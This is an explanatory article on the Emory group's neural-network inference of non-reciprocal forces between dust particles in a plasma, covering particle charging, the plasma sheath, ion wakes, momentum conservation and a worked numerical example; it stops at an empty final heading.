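# Non-reciprocal forces between dust particles in a plasma, as inferred by Emory's neural network

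## Dusty plasma and the experiment behind the April 2026 reports

A dusty plasma is an ionized gas containing small, electrically charged solid particles. The forces between two of these particles can be non-reciprocal, meaning that the force on one is not equal and opposite to the force on the other. Four physicists at Emory University in Atlanta measured these forces by tracking between nine and 18 plastic spheres in a vacuum chamber and fitting a small neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, to the recorded motion. Their paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2025, and the press reported it widely for a second time in April 2026.

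A plasma is a gas in which some or all of the atoms have lost electrons. It contains nearly equal numbers of free electrons and positive ions, so it is close to neutral overall. Lightning and the solar wind are plasmas, and according to *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma*, Emory University's press release for the paper, plasma makes up an estimated 99.9% of the visible universe. Much of this plasma contains dust. Merlino (2021), in *Dusty plasmas*, gives the particles' size as roughly 10 nanometres to 10 micrometres and lists planetary rings, comet tails, chip-making equipment and fusion devices among the places they occur.

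Dust is a nuisance to chip makers and fusion engineers, according to Merlino and Goree (2004) in *Dusty Plasmas in the Laboratory, Industry, and Space*, but in a laboratory, researchers can observe its particles individually, which they can't do with the ions and electrons of an ordinary plasma. Neighbouring dust particles are typically more than 100 micrometres apart, according to *Multi-Particle Tracking in Complex Plasmas Using a Simplified and Compact U-Net*, so a laser and a camera can pick out each one.

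### How a particle charges

In the Emory chamber, the electrons had a temperature of 1 to 2 electronvolts and the argon ions had one of about 0.04 (an electronvolt corresponds to some 11,600 kelvin). Because electrons are also far lighter, a typical electron moved more than a thousand times as fast as a typical ion. Many more electrons than ions therefore hit an uncharged sphere in such a gas, and the electrons stay on it.

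The charge eventually levels off, as Yu (2024) describes in *Inferring force laws from many-body systems in dusty plasma by machine learning*, the doctoral thesis of the paper's first author. As the sphere becomes more negative, it repels more of the approaching electrons and attracts more ions, until the two currents onto its surface cancel. For the spheres at Emory, this happens at a negative charge equal to that of 10,000 to 50,000 electrons.

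Such figures are rough. Yu says direct charge measurements are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, partly because a metal probe is big enough to disturb the plasma around it. The alternative is to calculate the charge, usually with orbital-motion-limited (OML) theory, the standard account of particle charging. In this theory, charge is proportional to a particle's diameter. The calculation requires the local densities and temperatures of electrons and ions, which are also hard to measure near an electrode.

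### Levitation and the ion stream

The electrode at the bottom of the chamber also becomes negative, by 5 to 15 volts in these experiments, because fast electrons reach it more readily than ions do. It then repels electrons from a thin layer of gas just above it, called the plasma sheath. The sheath holds more ions than electrons and has a strong electric field pointing down toward the electrode. The field generally reaches several thousand volts per metre in low-temperature plasmas of this type, according to *Using Dust as Probes to Determine Sheath Extent and Structure* (2016).

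A downward electric field pushes a negative particle upward, and the particle floats where the push equals its weight. A plastic sphere 9.46 micrometres across, one of the sizes in the Emory experiments, has a mass of about 0.67 nanograms and a weight of about 6.6 × 10⁻¹² newtons. If it carries 15,000 surplus electrons, a field of about 2,700 volts per metre holds it up. The balance is stable because the field weakens with height, so a sphere that sinks is pushed back up by the stronger field below, and one that rises falls back.

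How high a particle floats depends on the field's profile and on the particle's charge-to-mass ratio, as *Determination of the levitation limits of dust particles within the sheath* (2011) explains. Mass grows with the cube of the diameter and charge grows more slowly, so heavier spheres settle lower. Particles of mixed sizes therefore float at a range of heights. This is useful for studying forces between particles at different heights, but it makes the effect of a particle's size hard to separate from the effect of its position, because the plasma changes steeply through the sheath. Theory offers limited help, since there is no complete and self-consistent theory of the sheath, according to the same 2011 paper.

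The electric field that lifts the dust pushes the positive ions the other way. Ions must reach at least the Bohm speed before they enter a sheath. This speed is the square root of the ratio of the electron temperature (in energy units) to the ion's mass. For argon at the electron temperatures in the Emory chamber, it is between 1.5 and 2.2 kilometres per second. Even the slowest of these ions will exceed 2 kilometres per second after falling through one more volt inside the sheath without a collision. In the main body of the plasma, the random thermal speed of the same ions is only about 500 metres per second.

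The particles hang in a fast downward flow of ions. The ions reach the higher of two particles first, so it matters which one is higher. Each particle bends the paths of passing ions, which concentrates extra positive charge in a region below it. This region, called the ion wake, causes the one-sided forces.

### Screening and the force between two particles

Two negatively charged particles in a vacuum repel each other with the Coulomb force, which falls off as the inverse square of distance. In a plasma, the repulsion falls off faster because of an effect called screening. Each particle attracts ions and repels electrons, and the resulting surplus of positive charge around it partly cancels its electric field farther away.

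Two quantities fix where the particles are. The height *z* is a particle's vertical position in the sheath, and the horizontal separation *ρ* is the distance between two particles in the horizontal plane. For particles *i* and *j* at the same height, with charges *q*ᵢ and *q*ⱼ, the screened Coulomb force, also called the Yukawa force, is

F = (qᵢqⱼ / 4πε₀ρ) × (1/ρ + 1/λ) × e^(−ρ/λ)

where ε₀ is the electric constant and λ is the screening length, the distance that sets how fast the force dies away. When *ρ* is much smaller than λ, the expression reduces to the ordinary Coulomb force. At a separation of one screening length the force is about 74% of its unscreened value, at three screening lengths about 20%, and at five only 4%.

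The textbook derivation, which Yu sets out in the thesis, starts with a uniform, neutral plasma and adds one charged particle. It assumes that the electrons and ions around the particle are in thermal equilibrium, and that the electrical energy of each is small compared with its thermal energy. The screening length λ is then given by 1/λ² = (e²n/ε₀)(1/kTᵢ + 1/kTₑ), where *e* is the elementary charge, *n* the density of electrons or of ions, and kTᵢ and kTₑ the ion and electron temperatures in energy units. This expression doesn't include any property of the dust particle, so a large sphere and a small one in the same plasma should have the same λ.

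Yu acknowledges that the assumptions hold poorly. For a charge of 15,000 electrons and a screening length of 1 millimetre, the potential half a millimetre away is about 0.026 volts. An ion's thermal energy at room temperature is also about 0.026 electronvolts, so the ratio of potential to thermal energy is about one, while the derivation assumes it is far below one. The sheath is also not neutral, and its ions are streaming.

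Ion streaming makes the screening length λ much longer. Slow, cold ions would dominate the formula and give a λ of 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres at the densities in the Emory chamber. Ions moving faster than the speed of sound in the plasma have little time to gather round a particle, so electrons do most of the screening. Electrons alone would give a λ of 1 to 2 millimetres.

A camera records a particle's position over time, which gives its acceleration but not its mass. The Emory group therefore worked with the reduced force, written *f*, which is the force on a particle divided by its mass and has the units of acceleration. The largest spheres in the experiments, 12.8 micrometres across, have about four times the mass of the smallest, which are 8.00 micrometres across. Equal and opposite forces between two such spheres would give the smaller one about four times the acceleration of the larger,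 so unequal reduced forces alone do not show that the forces are non-reciprocal.

### The chamber and the camera

The group made its plasma by feeding 2 to 7 watts of radio-frequency power into an aluminium disk 15 centimetres across, in argon at very low pressure. It shook a small reservoir to drop melamine-formaldehyde spheres into the gas, where they floated about 4.2 millimetres above the disk. The group mixed spheres of three manufactured sizes because it wanted a method that would treat each particle individually.

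Undisturbed particles in such a trap tend to settle near fixed positions, and their small vibrations carry information only about the forces near those positions. A magnet inside the electrode kept the particles moving. Its field, about 0.04 tesla at the particles' height, was uneven enough to make the ion flow swirl, and the ions dragged the particles around with them. The circulating particles passed one another at many different separations and heights, and each encounter provided more data on how one particle's acceleration depends on where the others are.

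The group tracked the particles in three dimensions with a technique that Yu and Justin Burton, the experimentalist who supervised the thesis, had developed earlier. An oscillating mirror swept a thin horizontal sheet of laser light up and down through the cloud 200 times a second. A camera above took 8,000 pictures a second, or about 40 in each vertical sweep, and the group worked out each particle's height from the pictures in which it lit up. The technique located particles to within 50 micrometres horizontally and 100 micrometres vertically. Because it needed only one camera, the group did not have to do the delicate work of matching each particle across several views. It could follow individual particles for minutes at a time.

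### Four authors and a long publication history

Wentao Yu, then a doctoral student, ran the experiments with Burton and wrote all the code. Eslam Abdelaleem, also a graduate student at the time, checked the code. Ilya Nemenman, a theoretical physicist who mostly works on living systems, was joint senior author with Burton. All four worked out the machine-learning method together. Nemenman said in the press release that settling the network's structure took more than a year of weekly meetings.

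The work predates the 2026 news reports. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues posted the first preprint of *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* on 8 October 2023 and revised it in September 2024 and April 2025. ScienceBlog's *AI Reveals Hidden Physics in Cosmic Dust* gives 31 July 2025 as the day PNAS published the paper, while a bibliographic record of the journal version gives 5 August. Emory's science blog, eScienceCommons, carried the university's press release, *AI reveals new physics in dusty plasma*, on 12 August.

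The ScienceDaily item of 23 April 2026 reported no new experiment. ScienceDaily republishes research institutions' press releases, and the item was that same 2025 release. On 10 March 2026 the National Academy of Sciences announced that the paper had won the 2025 Cozzarelli Prize for the physical and mathematical sciences. PNAS gives six of these prizes each year, and the 2025 winners were chosen from more than 3,600 articles across all subjects. Emory did not report the award on its own site until 12 May, in *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026).

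In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy chose Burton and Nemenman to lead a follow-up project, according to *Emory scientists selected for U.S. Genesis Mission awards to speed discovery* (Clark, 2026). They plan to go from a laboratory system of 2,000 particles to plasmas on astrophysical scales. Nemenman describes the ultimate goal as an equivalent of the ideal gas law for more complex systems.

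### What the reports claimed

Most of the coverage relies on statements in Emory's 2025 release. In the best-known one, Nemenman said the group's model captures the one-sided forces with "more than 99%" accuracy. This figure corresponds to an R² above 0.99 in the paper, which measures how closely the model's accelerations match the measured ones. Nemenman also said that a "leading" particle attracts the "trailing" one, while the trailing particle always repels the leader. In the laboratory, the leading particle is the upper one, which the ions reach first. Emory compared the pair to two boats on a lake, each moving in the other's wake. Nemenman added that some physicists had expected the effect but had lacked a precise approximation for it.

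The release also announced a correction to a longstanding theory of charging, which held that the charge on a dust particle grows in proportion to its radius. Nemenman agreed that larger particles carry more charge but said the increase is not necessarily proportional and depends on the density and temperature of the plasma.

The Emory group also found that the force between two particles weakens with distance at a rate that depends on their size. In the theory that the release describes, the force falls off exponentially at a rate independent of size.

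## What a non-reciprocal force is, and what becomes of Newton's third law

A force has a size and a direction, so a definition of non-reciprocity has to compare vectors. Let **F**ᵢⱼ be the force on particle *i* from particle *j*. Under Newton's third law, **F**ᵢⱼ = −**F**ⱼᵢ, which means that the two forces have the same size and point in opposite directions. The forces are non-reciprocal when

**F**ᵢⱼ ≠ −**F**ⱼᵢ

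*Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Burton's laboratory, defines the term this way. It adds that the forces in a dusty plasma are unequal in size and also do not point along the line between the particles.

The condition in the PNAS paper, Fᵢⱼ ≠ Fⱼᵢ, has no minus sign because Fᵢⱼ there is a number, not a vector. Yu and colleagues call it a magnitude, but it is positive if particle *j* repels particle *i* horizontally and negative if *j* attracts *i*. Two particles that repel each other equally have Fᵢⱼ = Fⱼᵢ, and the corresponding vectors are equal and opposite. For the horizontal forces, which are the only ones the group inferred, this condition is therefore equivalent to the vector condition.

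Fruchart and Vitelli (2026), in *Nonreciprocal many-body physics*, classify degrees of non-reciprocity by the signs of the forces. Non-reciprocity is weak if both particles repel, or both attract, with different strengths. It is unidirectional if only one particle acts on the other, and antagonistic if one attracts while the other repels. The leading and trailing particles that Nemenman described are an antagonistic pair. Fruchart and Vitelli also review other uses of "non-reciprocal", such as for the scattering of waves and the coupling of neurons, and many of these uses have nothing to do with Newton's third law.

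### Where the missing momentum goes

One dust particle can push another harder than the other pushes back, even though dust particles act on each other through electric forces and Newton's third law holds for the electric force between any two slow-moving charges. These facts would contradict one another only if the measured force on a particle came from the other dust particle alone.

It actually comes partly from the plasma. What an experimenter measures is an effective force, the change in the force on one particle when a second is nearby. Let **D** be the direct electric force on particle 1 from particle 2, so that the direct force on particle 2 is −**D**. Particle 2 also disturbs the ions around particle 1, which changes the ions' force on particle 1 by an amount **G**₁. Particle 1 changes the ions' force on particle 2 by **G**₂. The effective forces are then

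**F**₁₂ = **D** + **G**₁ and **F**₂₁ = −**D** + **G**₂

When the two forces are added, the direct parts cancel, leaving **G**₁ + **G**₂. This sum need not be zero, because the reactions to **G**₁ and **G**₂ are the forces −**G**₁ and −**G**₂ on the ions. With the ions included, all the forces add up to zero and the third law holds. It fails only for the effective forces between the particles, because these leave out the forces on the ions.

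Suppose a lower particle floats a little to the right of an upper one. The positive ion wake below the upper particle pulls the lower one to the left, and the lower particle pulls the ions in the wake to the right just as hard. Those ions stream downward and pass their rightward momentum to gas atoms or the electrode, not to the upper particle.

The ion stream has plenty of momentum for this. Two particles half a millimetre apart, with 15,000 surplus electrons each and a screening length of half a millimetre, repel each other with about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ newtons. At a density of 4 × 10¹³ ions per cubic metre and a speed of 2 kilometres per second, the ions crossing one square millimetre carry momentum downward at a rate of about 10⁻¹¹ newtons, roughly 70 times the repulsion. This density fits the cold-ion screening length of 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres. Deflecting these ions sideways by only about one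 degree would produce an imbalance as large as the repulsion.

Fruchart and Vitelli cite a parallel example from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, in which two charges moving at right angles to each other exert forces that are not equal and opposite, and the electromagnetic field takes up the difference in momentum. This is why the first of the three statements above applies only to slow charges. The ions in the sheath move at less than a hundred-thousandth of the speed of light, so the effect is negligible for them. Fruchart and Vitelli treat the third law as formally equivalent to the conservation of momentum, which holds in both cases once we count the momentum that is carried away.

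Forces between dust particles can still be reciprocal when the plasma is left out of the description. In thermodynamic equilibrium, effective forces obey the third law, according to *Structural correlations in diffusiophoretic colloidal mixtures with nonreciprocal interactions* (2015). This is because both forces then follow from a single free energy, which depends only on the particles' relative positions. Moving particle 1 slightly to the right changes this energy exactly as much as moving particle 2 the same distance to the left, so the forces must be equal and opposite. The screened Coulomb force is reciprocal for this reason, since its derivation assumes thermal equilibrium. A steady stream of ions is not in equilibrium, and it lasts only as long as the power supply sustains the plasma.

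Theorists can also restore reciprocity mathematically. Shi, Moessner and colleagues (2025), in *Hamiltonian description of nonreciprocal interactions*, add auxiliary variables to a non-reciprocal system so that standard methods for reciprocal systems apply to it. TU Dresden's *Newton Reloaded* (2026), a press release for the journal version in *Nature Physics*, illustrates this with a flock in which every bird has a fictitious partner and the real birds interact reciprocally with these partners. Unlike the partners, which exist only in the calculation, the ions in a plasma are physical particles that carry momentum.

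### Unequal masses, varying charge and drag

Unequal reduced forces can come from a difference in mass alone. For two unequal spheres at the same height, the Emory network predicted reduced forces that differed by a factor of 2.6. When Yu and colleagues multiplied the heavier sphere's curve by 2.6, it coincided with the lighter one's across the range of separations. They interpreted the factor as the ratio of the masses and concluded that the forces themselves were equal.

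This interpretation needs support from outside the acceleration data. Bartnick, Kaiser and colleagues (2015), in *Emerging activity in bilayered dispersions with wake-mediated interactions*, point out that if two forces are unequal in the same proportion at every distance, changing the masses in the equations makes the forces reciprocal without altering the motion. Accelerations alone therefore cannot distinguish a 2.6-fold difference in mass from a constant 2.6-fold difference in force. An experimenter needs either a separate estimate of the masses, which the Emory group obtained from gas drag, or two particles of nearly the same size.

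The charge on a particle in the sheath varies with its height, but a difference in charge does not by itself make the direct forces between two particles unequal. Suppose that an upper sphere carries 10,000 surplus electrons and a lower one 20,000. The direct force on each sphere is proportional to the product of the two charges, *q*ᵢ*q*ⱼ, so doubling one charge doubles both forces. The network's predictions fit this. For two nearly identical particles at a shared height, the reduced force more than doubled for both particles over a descent of 200 micrometres.

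Bartnick and colleagues apply the same reasoning to wakes. In their model, the positive charge in a particle's wake is proportional to the particle's own charge. Multiplying one particle's wake charge by the other particle's charge therefore gives the same result whichever particle's wake is used, so two particles at the same height interact reciprocally even if their charges differ. If their heights differ, the interaction is not reciprocal, because the lower particle is closer to the upper one's wake than the upper particle is to the lower one's.

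Non-reciprocal forces also differ from non-conservative ones, though people sometimes confuse the two. A force is non-conservative if it can do net work on a particle that travels around a closed loop. Gas drag is non-conservative because it takes energy from a moving particle all the way round. The push of the swirling ions at Emory is also non-conservative, because it can add energy on every lap. Both forces act even on a particle that is alone in the chamber, where reciprocity doesn't apply because there is no second dust particle.

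A force between two bodies can be non-conservative or non-reciprocal without being both. Friction between two sliding blocks is non-conservative, but the blocks exert equal and opposite forces on each other. In Bartnick and colleagues' model, each particle of a non-reciprocal pair moves in a potential that the other creates, so the force on it is conservative as long as the other stays still. The two potentials differ, and the pair has no common potential energy. Once both particles move, they can gain energy from their surroundings.

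### A pair that accelerates itself

Imagine two identical spheres in empty space, each with a mass of 0.67 nanograms. The right-hand sphere attracts the left-hand one with a force of 10⁻¹⁴ newtons, while the left-hand sphere repels the right-hand one with the same force. Both forces point to the right. The distance between the spheres stays the same, and the pair as a whole accelerates to the right at 15 millimetres per second squared. For any two particles, the acceleration of the centre of mass is

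**a** = (**F**₁₂ + **F**₂₁) / (m₁ + m₂)

which is zero if the forces obey the third law. This pair would reach 0.9 metres per second after a minute and would go on gaining speed and energy forever, with no source for either. No such pair can exist in empty space.

In a plasma, a pair of dust particles can propel itself to the right because the ions take up an equal amount of momentum to the left. The ions also supply the energy, which they gained by falling through the electric field of the sheath. Drag from the gas limits the pair's speed, and at a pressure of 1 pascal it would hold two spheres of this size to about 12 millimetres per second. Keeping them at that speed would take 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts, a tiny fraction of the 2 to 7 watts that the Emory group fed into its plasma. If the group switched off the power, the ion stream would stop and the extra force would disappear.

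Two particles with non-reciprocal forces between them travel together only if the forces also hold them at a fixed distance. Bartnick and colleagues worked out when this happens for particles in two layers, one above the other. They split the force into a reciprocal part, which changes the distance between the particles, and a non-reciprocal part, which moves both in the same direction. A stable travelling pair forms at a horizontal separation where the reciprocal part is zero and the non-reciprocal part is not. In their calculations, this required a wake charge of more than about 74% of the particle's own charge. With a weaker wake, the particles stayed stacked vertically or, nearer the threshold, even a very small thermal disturbance separated them.

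Their example does not carry over directly to the Emory particles, because its two layers held charges of opposite sign. Bartnick and colleagues say that particles with charges of the same sign could also form travelling pairs, for instance if the direct force and the wake force had different screening lengths. In larger groups, one-sided forces can also cause rotation. Shu and colleagues note that these forces can exert a net torque on a cluster whose particles are unevenly spaced.

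### Ten thousand particles in water

Media other than plasma can also produce one-sided forces. Physics World's *Time crystal emerges in acoustic tweezers* describes pairs of unlike particles in a standing sound wave that draw energy from the wave and begin to oscillate. The largest of the recent experiments used colloidal particles, microscopic particles suspended in a liquid. Hara, Okada and colleagues (2025), in *Arrested coarsening in active colloidal suspensions driven by nonreciprocal electrohydrodynamic interactions*, observed more than 10,000 of them for an hour. Earlier experiments of this kind had involved clusters of at most five particles. *Physical Review Letters* published the paper on 6 August 2026, according to Tokyo University of Science's *Tiny Particles Defy Action-Reaction Symmetry to Stay in Motion* (2026).

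The group mixed polystyrene spheres with radii of 1 and 1.5 micrometres in slightly salty water. They put the mixture between two glass plates 30 micrometres apart, each with a transparent conducting coating, and applied an alternating voltage of 5 volts at 1,000 cycles per second. The spheres distort the electric field near the plates, and the distorted field drives dissolved ions along the surface. The ions drag water with them, and the resulting flow draws neighbouring spheres together. The flow depends on the square of the field, so it does not reverse when the voltage does.

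The flow around a sphere grows roughly as the fourth power of its radius. In the group's model, the attraction on sphere *i* from sphere *j* is proportional to

ℓⱼ⁴ r / (r² + ℓⱼ²)^(5/2)

where *r* is the distance between their centres and ℓⱼ is the radius of sphere *j*. The radius of sphere *i* does not appear. The direct electric force in a plasma contains the symmetric product of two charges, but this attraction depends only on the size of the sphere that causes it. When a large and a small sphere touch, the formula makes the pull on the small one 3.4 times as strong as the pull on the large one. The small sphere presses against the large one, and the pair moves off with the large one in front.

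Ten such pairs moved at an average of 0.51 micrometres per second. They kept a roughly straight course for up to about ten seconds before thermal motion turned them and eventually separated them. In water, friction overwhelms inertia, so a force sets a sphere's velocity rather than its acceleration. Hara and colleagues therefore followed a centre weighted by friction instead of mass. Equal and opposite forces cannot move this centre, so a pair's steady motion is evidence that the forces do not cancel. Their model gives a speed of 0.69 micrometres per second for a touching pair. The agreement is weak support for the model, because they had adjusted the strength of the attraction to match the observed speed.

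The pairs gathered into larger clusters, which kept splitting and re-forming for the full hour. For comparison, the group ran the experiment with about 10,000 large spheres and no small ones. Any two large spheres attract each other equally, and they soon settled into motionless crystals even though the voltage stayed on.

Lee (2026), in *Physicists Made 10,000 Particles Defy Newton's Third Law for an Hour*, reported that the system "defied" Newton's third law. As in the plasma, only the effective forces between the particles violated it. The water and the plates took up the missing momentum, and the voltage source supplied the energy.

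The group's simulations, which included only forces between pairs of spheres, also produced clusters that kept rearranging. In the mixture, these clusters grew larger than the real ones, probably because the model left out how many spheres together alter the flow. Another simulation kept the attractions unequal but made the front sphere of each pair the smaller one. The pairs still propelled themselves, so unequal attraction was enough to set them moving. But the clusters largely stopped breaking up, which showed that their break-up also depended on the larger sphere being in front.

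## How streaming ions make the force one-sided

A charged particle bends the paths of the ions that stream past it, and the bent paths create the ion wake. Take a sphere with 15,000 surplus electrons and an argon ion that comes down at 2 kilometres per second, 0.1 millimetres to one side. The sphere pulls the ion sideways, most strongly as the two draw level, and the ion leaves on a path that slants inward. For a small deflection and an unscreened pull, the angle in radians is

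θ ≈ 2r₀ / p, with r₀ = e|q| / (4πε₀mv²)

where *p* is the distance by which the ion would have missed the sphere's centre, and *m* and *v* are the ion's mass and speed. Here r₀ is 13 micrometres. The ion turns by about 15 degrees and crosses the vertical line through the sphere some 0.4 millimetres below it.

Ions pass the particle on every side, and their paths converge on the line below it, where they add positive charge. Block, Carstensen and colleagues (2012), in *Wake formation and wake field effects in complex plasmas*, compare the particle to an electrostatic lens that focuses ions about one electron Debye length away. This is the screening length that electrons alone would give (1 to 2 millimetres at Emory). The ions don't all meet at one point. An ion that passes at 0.2 millimetres is deflected half as much as one at 0.1 millimetres and crosses the line 1.5 millimetres down, so the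 extra charge forms a long streak. Each ion is gone in under a microsecond and others replace it, so the streak stays below the particle as the particle moves.

The sphere also absorbs ions, and absorption alone would leave a shortage of positive charge underneath. Ludwig, Miloch and colleagues (2012), in *On the Wake Structure in Streaming Complex Plasmas*, treat absorption and deflection as the two main processes that shape a wake. In the example, deflection dominates because only ions aimed within about 12 micrometres of the sphere's centre hit its surface, while the sphere noticeably deflects ions ten times as far out.

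### Why no matching cloud forms above

In a plasma at rest, slow ions gather evenly around a negative dust particle, but fast ions can't. An argon ion moving at 2 kilometres per second has a kinetic energy of about 0.8 electronvolts, about 30 times the energy of its attraction to the particle from half a millimetre away. It therefore barely changes course before it draws level with the particle. It keeps the inward velocity it gains there, so the ions crowd together below the particle. Hamaguchi and Farouki (1994), in *Plasma-particulate interactions in nonuniform plasmas with finite flows*, likewise found that ions do not join the screening cloud when they flow much faster than their random thermal motion.

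The crowding below also has little effect on the ions above. A disturbance in ion density spreads through the plasma at roughly the Bohm speed, but the ions in a sheath flow downward at least that fast, so they carry the disturbance away from the upper particle. Block and colleagues say this is why a lower particle has so little influence on an upper one.

A wake can also form in slower flow. The Mach number *M* is the ion speed divided by the Bohm speed, and Ludwig and colleagues calculated a clear ion focus at *M* = 0.375, with the ions moving at about twice their thermal speed. In the simulations of *Dust charging in dynamic ion wakes* (2019), the ion focuses of two close particles merged below the downstream particle when the flow was subsonic, but at *M* = 1 the size and density of a wake hardly depended on how close the other particle was.

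### Calculating the wake

In 1995, Vladimirov and Nambu, in *Collective mechanism for attraction of charged particulates in plasmas with finite flows*, derived an attraction between stationary particles in an ion stream faster than the Bohm speed. They treated the ions as a cold stream and calculated how it responds to a fixed charge. The resulting potential has two parts. One is the usual screened potential, with the electron Debye length λₑ as its screening length. The other comes from sound-like waves in the ion stream that travel against the flow exactly as fast as the flow carries them down, and so remain in place behind the particle. Directly below the particle, at a distance *d*, this wave part is approximately

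Φ ≈ (q / 4πε₀d) × 2cos(d/L) / (1 − 1/M²), with L = λₑ√(M² − 1)

The charge *q* is negative, so the potential is positive wherever the cosine is negative, and a second negative particle has a lower energy there. At *M* = 1.5, the first such region lies between 1.8 and 5.3 electron Debye lengths downstream. Vladimirov and Nambu compared the effect to the pairing of electrons in a superconductor, where two negative charges also attract each other through the material around them. Their formula applies only near the central line and beyond a distance of *L*. It also becomes infinite at *M* = 1, about the speed at which ions enter a sheath, where its assumptions fail.

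Ishihara and Vladimirov (1997), in *Wake potential of a dust grain in a plasma with ion flow*, calculated the potential away from the central line. They found that in a plasma without collisions, where ions flow faster than the ion sound speed, the potential oscillates within a cone behind the particle, with minima every few Debye lengths both along and across the flow. They suggested that this regular pattern might help explain the crystals that dust forms in laboratory plasmas.

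Martin Lampe and colleagues published another calculation for a collisionless plasma in 2000, using linear response, which assumes that the particle disturbs the plasma only weakly. According to Ludwig and colleagues, Lampe's group found that the screening length grows with the flow speed and is always longer across the stream than upstream. Ludwig and colleagues confirmed that the length grows with flow speed, but found that it is longer upstream than across the stream below the Bohm speed.

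Ludwig and colleagues used a linear-response calculation, which included the ions' thermal motion and their collisions with gas atoms, and a particle-in-cell simulation, which did not assume that the disturbance was weak. The simulation followed at least 10 million electrons and ions through the electric field that they and the dust produced, and the dust particle charged up by collecting them. The two methods agreed on the main features. The highest positive potential lay one to two electron Debye lengths below the particle, somewhat farther down than the densest ions, and moved farther down as the flow speed increased. For a charge of 10,000 electrons and a temperature ratio of 30 between electrons and ions, the linear calculation gave a peak of about 22 millivolts at *M* = 0.375. Warmer ions blurred the pattern. In a subsonic flow, there was a single weak peak when the electrons were ten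 times as hot as the ions, and three peaks when they were 100 times as hot.

A long train of peaks is unlikely in a real sheath. *Collision induced amplification of wakes in streaming plasmas* (2017) explains that several peaks appear when the ions have a Maxwellian velocity distribution, the bell-shaped spread of a gas in equilibrium, and that other distributions usually give one pronounced peak. Ions in a sheath do not have a Maxwellian distribution because some of them take an electron from a slow gas atom, which becomes a slow ion that the field then accelerates from near rest. The sheath is also far from uniform, and its changes in density and ion speed can weaken the wake and remove its oscillations.

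### A fixed positive charge below each particle

Most simulations of many particles simplify the wake to a positive charge *q̃*|*q*| at a fixed distance *h* directly below each particle of charge *q*. Each particle repels the others, and its wake charge attracts them. *Effect of strong wakes on waves in two-dimensional plasma crystals* (2013) calls this the Yukawa/point-wake model because both forces have the screened Coulomb form.

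Yu and colleagues used a version of it to test their method on artificial data. Let *r* be the distance between particles *i* and *j*, and *R* the distance from particle *i* to the wake charge of particle *j*. The energy of particle *i* in the field of *j* and its wake, as Yu and colleagues write it in their supplement, is equivalent to

φ = (qᵢqⱼ / 4πε₀λ) × [ Y(r) − q̃Y(R) / (1 + bY(R)) ], with Y(x) = (λ/x) e^(−x/λ)

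The first term is the screened repulsion between the particles. The second is the attraction to the wake. Because the wake is a spread-out cloud, the number *b* keeps this attraction finite at its centre. The force on particle *i* follows from how φ changes when *i* moves and *j* stays fixed. The force on *j* needs a separate calculation using the distance from *j* to the wake of *i*, which differs from *R* unless the particles float at the same height.

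The group set *q̃* = 0.5, *b* = 0.2 and λ = 0.8 millimetres, but gave no value for *h*. The group chose settings that made the simulated particles move like the real ones, so these numbers are not measurements of the wake.

Simulating the wake itself gives a weaker and more distant charge. In *Evolution of Ion Wake Characteristics with Experimental Conditions*, Banka, Vermillion and colleagues (2022) simulated ions flowing past one fixed particle under the conditions of an earlier experiment with 9.19-micrometre spheres in argon. The experiment's pressures, 0.5 to 2 pascals, cover the range used at Emory. They calculated the wake charge by adding up the ions below the particle in excess of the background density. Over 13 combinations of pressure and power, the wake charge was 6% to 22% of the particle's charge, and its centre was 0.4 to 0.9 millimetres below the particle. Higher pressure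 made the wake charge larger and brought it slightly closer to the particle, while power made little difference.

### A worked example

The following illustrative example leaves out screening and the cutoff *b*. Two particles of equal charge have a horizontal separation *ρ* of 0.3 millimetres, with *q̃* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.15 millimetres. Forces are in units of *q*²/4πε₀ per square millimetre. For a charge of 15,000 electrons, one unit is about 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ newtons.

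If the upper particle floats a distance Δ above the lower one, the horizontal forces are

lower particle: ρ / (ρ² + Δ²)^(3/2) − q̃ρ / (ρ² + (Δ − h)²)^(3/2)

upper particle: ρ / (ρ² + Δ²)^(3/2) − q̃ρ / (ρ² + (Δ + h)²)^(3/2)

where a positive value means repulsion. The only difference is the sign in front of *h*, since only the upper particle's wake hangs toward the other particle.

If Δ is 0.15 millimetres, the particles are 0.3354 millimetres apart, and the horizontal part of their repulsion is 0.3/0.3354³ = 7.95. The upper particle's wake is level with the lower particle and 0.3 millimetres away, so it pulls the lower particle with a force of 0.15/0.3³ = 5.56, leaving a net horizontal repulsion of 2.4. The lower particle's wake is 0.4243 millimetres from the upper particle, so its horizontal pull is only 0.15/0.4243³ = 1.96, leaving a net repulsion of 6.0 on the upper particle.

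| Height gap Δ (mm) | Repulsion on each | Wake's pull on the lower | Wake's pull on the upper | Net force on the lower | Net force on the upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3/0.3³ = 11.11 | 0.15/0.3354³ = 3.98 | 0.15/0.3354³ = 3.98 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.15 | 0.3/0.3354³ = 7.95 | 0.15/0.3³ = 5.56 | 0.15/0.4243³ = 1.96 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| 0.30 | 0.3/0.4243³ = 3.93 | 0.15/0.3354³ = 3.98 | 0.15/0.5408³ = 0.95 | −0.05 | 3.0 |

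At a gap of 0.30 millimetres, the upper particle weakly attracts the lower one, but the lower one repels the upper one. This is the pattern Nemenman described.

The attraction in the example is fragile because it is the small difference between two forces of nearly 4 units. It exists only for gaps between about 0.29 and 0.52 millimetres and never exceeds 0.14 units. Screening with λ = 0.8 millimetres raises it slightly at the 0.30-millimetre gap, to 0.17 units. The lower particle is closer to the wake than to the upper particle, so screening weakens the wake's pull less than the upper particle's repulsion. But adding the cutoff *b* = 0.2 as well replaces the attraction with a repulsion of 1.4 units on the lower particle and 2.9 units on the upper one.

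Without screening, values near the strong end of Banka and colleagues' range (*q̃* = 0.2 and *h* = 0.41 millimetres) also give repulsion on both particles at this gap, with 2.1 units on the lower particle and 3.8 on the upper. With these values, attraction begins at a gap of about 0.42 millimetres, where the lower particle is roughly level with the wake. The model thus robustly predicts unequal forces, but attraction depends on where the wake charge lies and how concentrated it is. Only experiments can show whether attraction occurs in a given plasma.

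### The vertical force at equal heights

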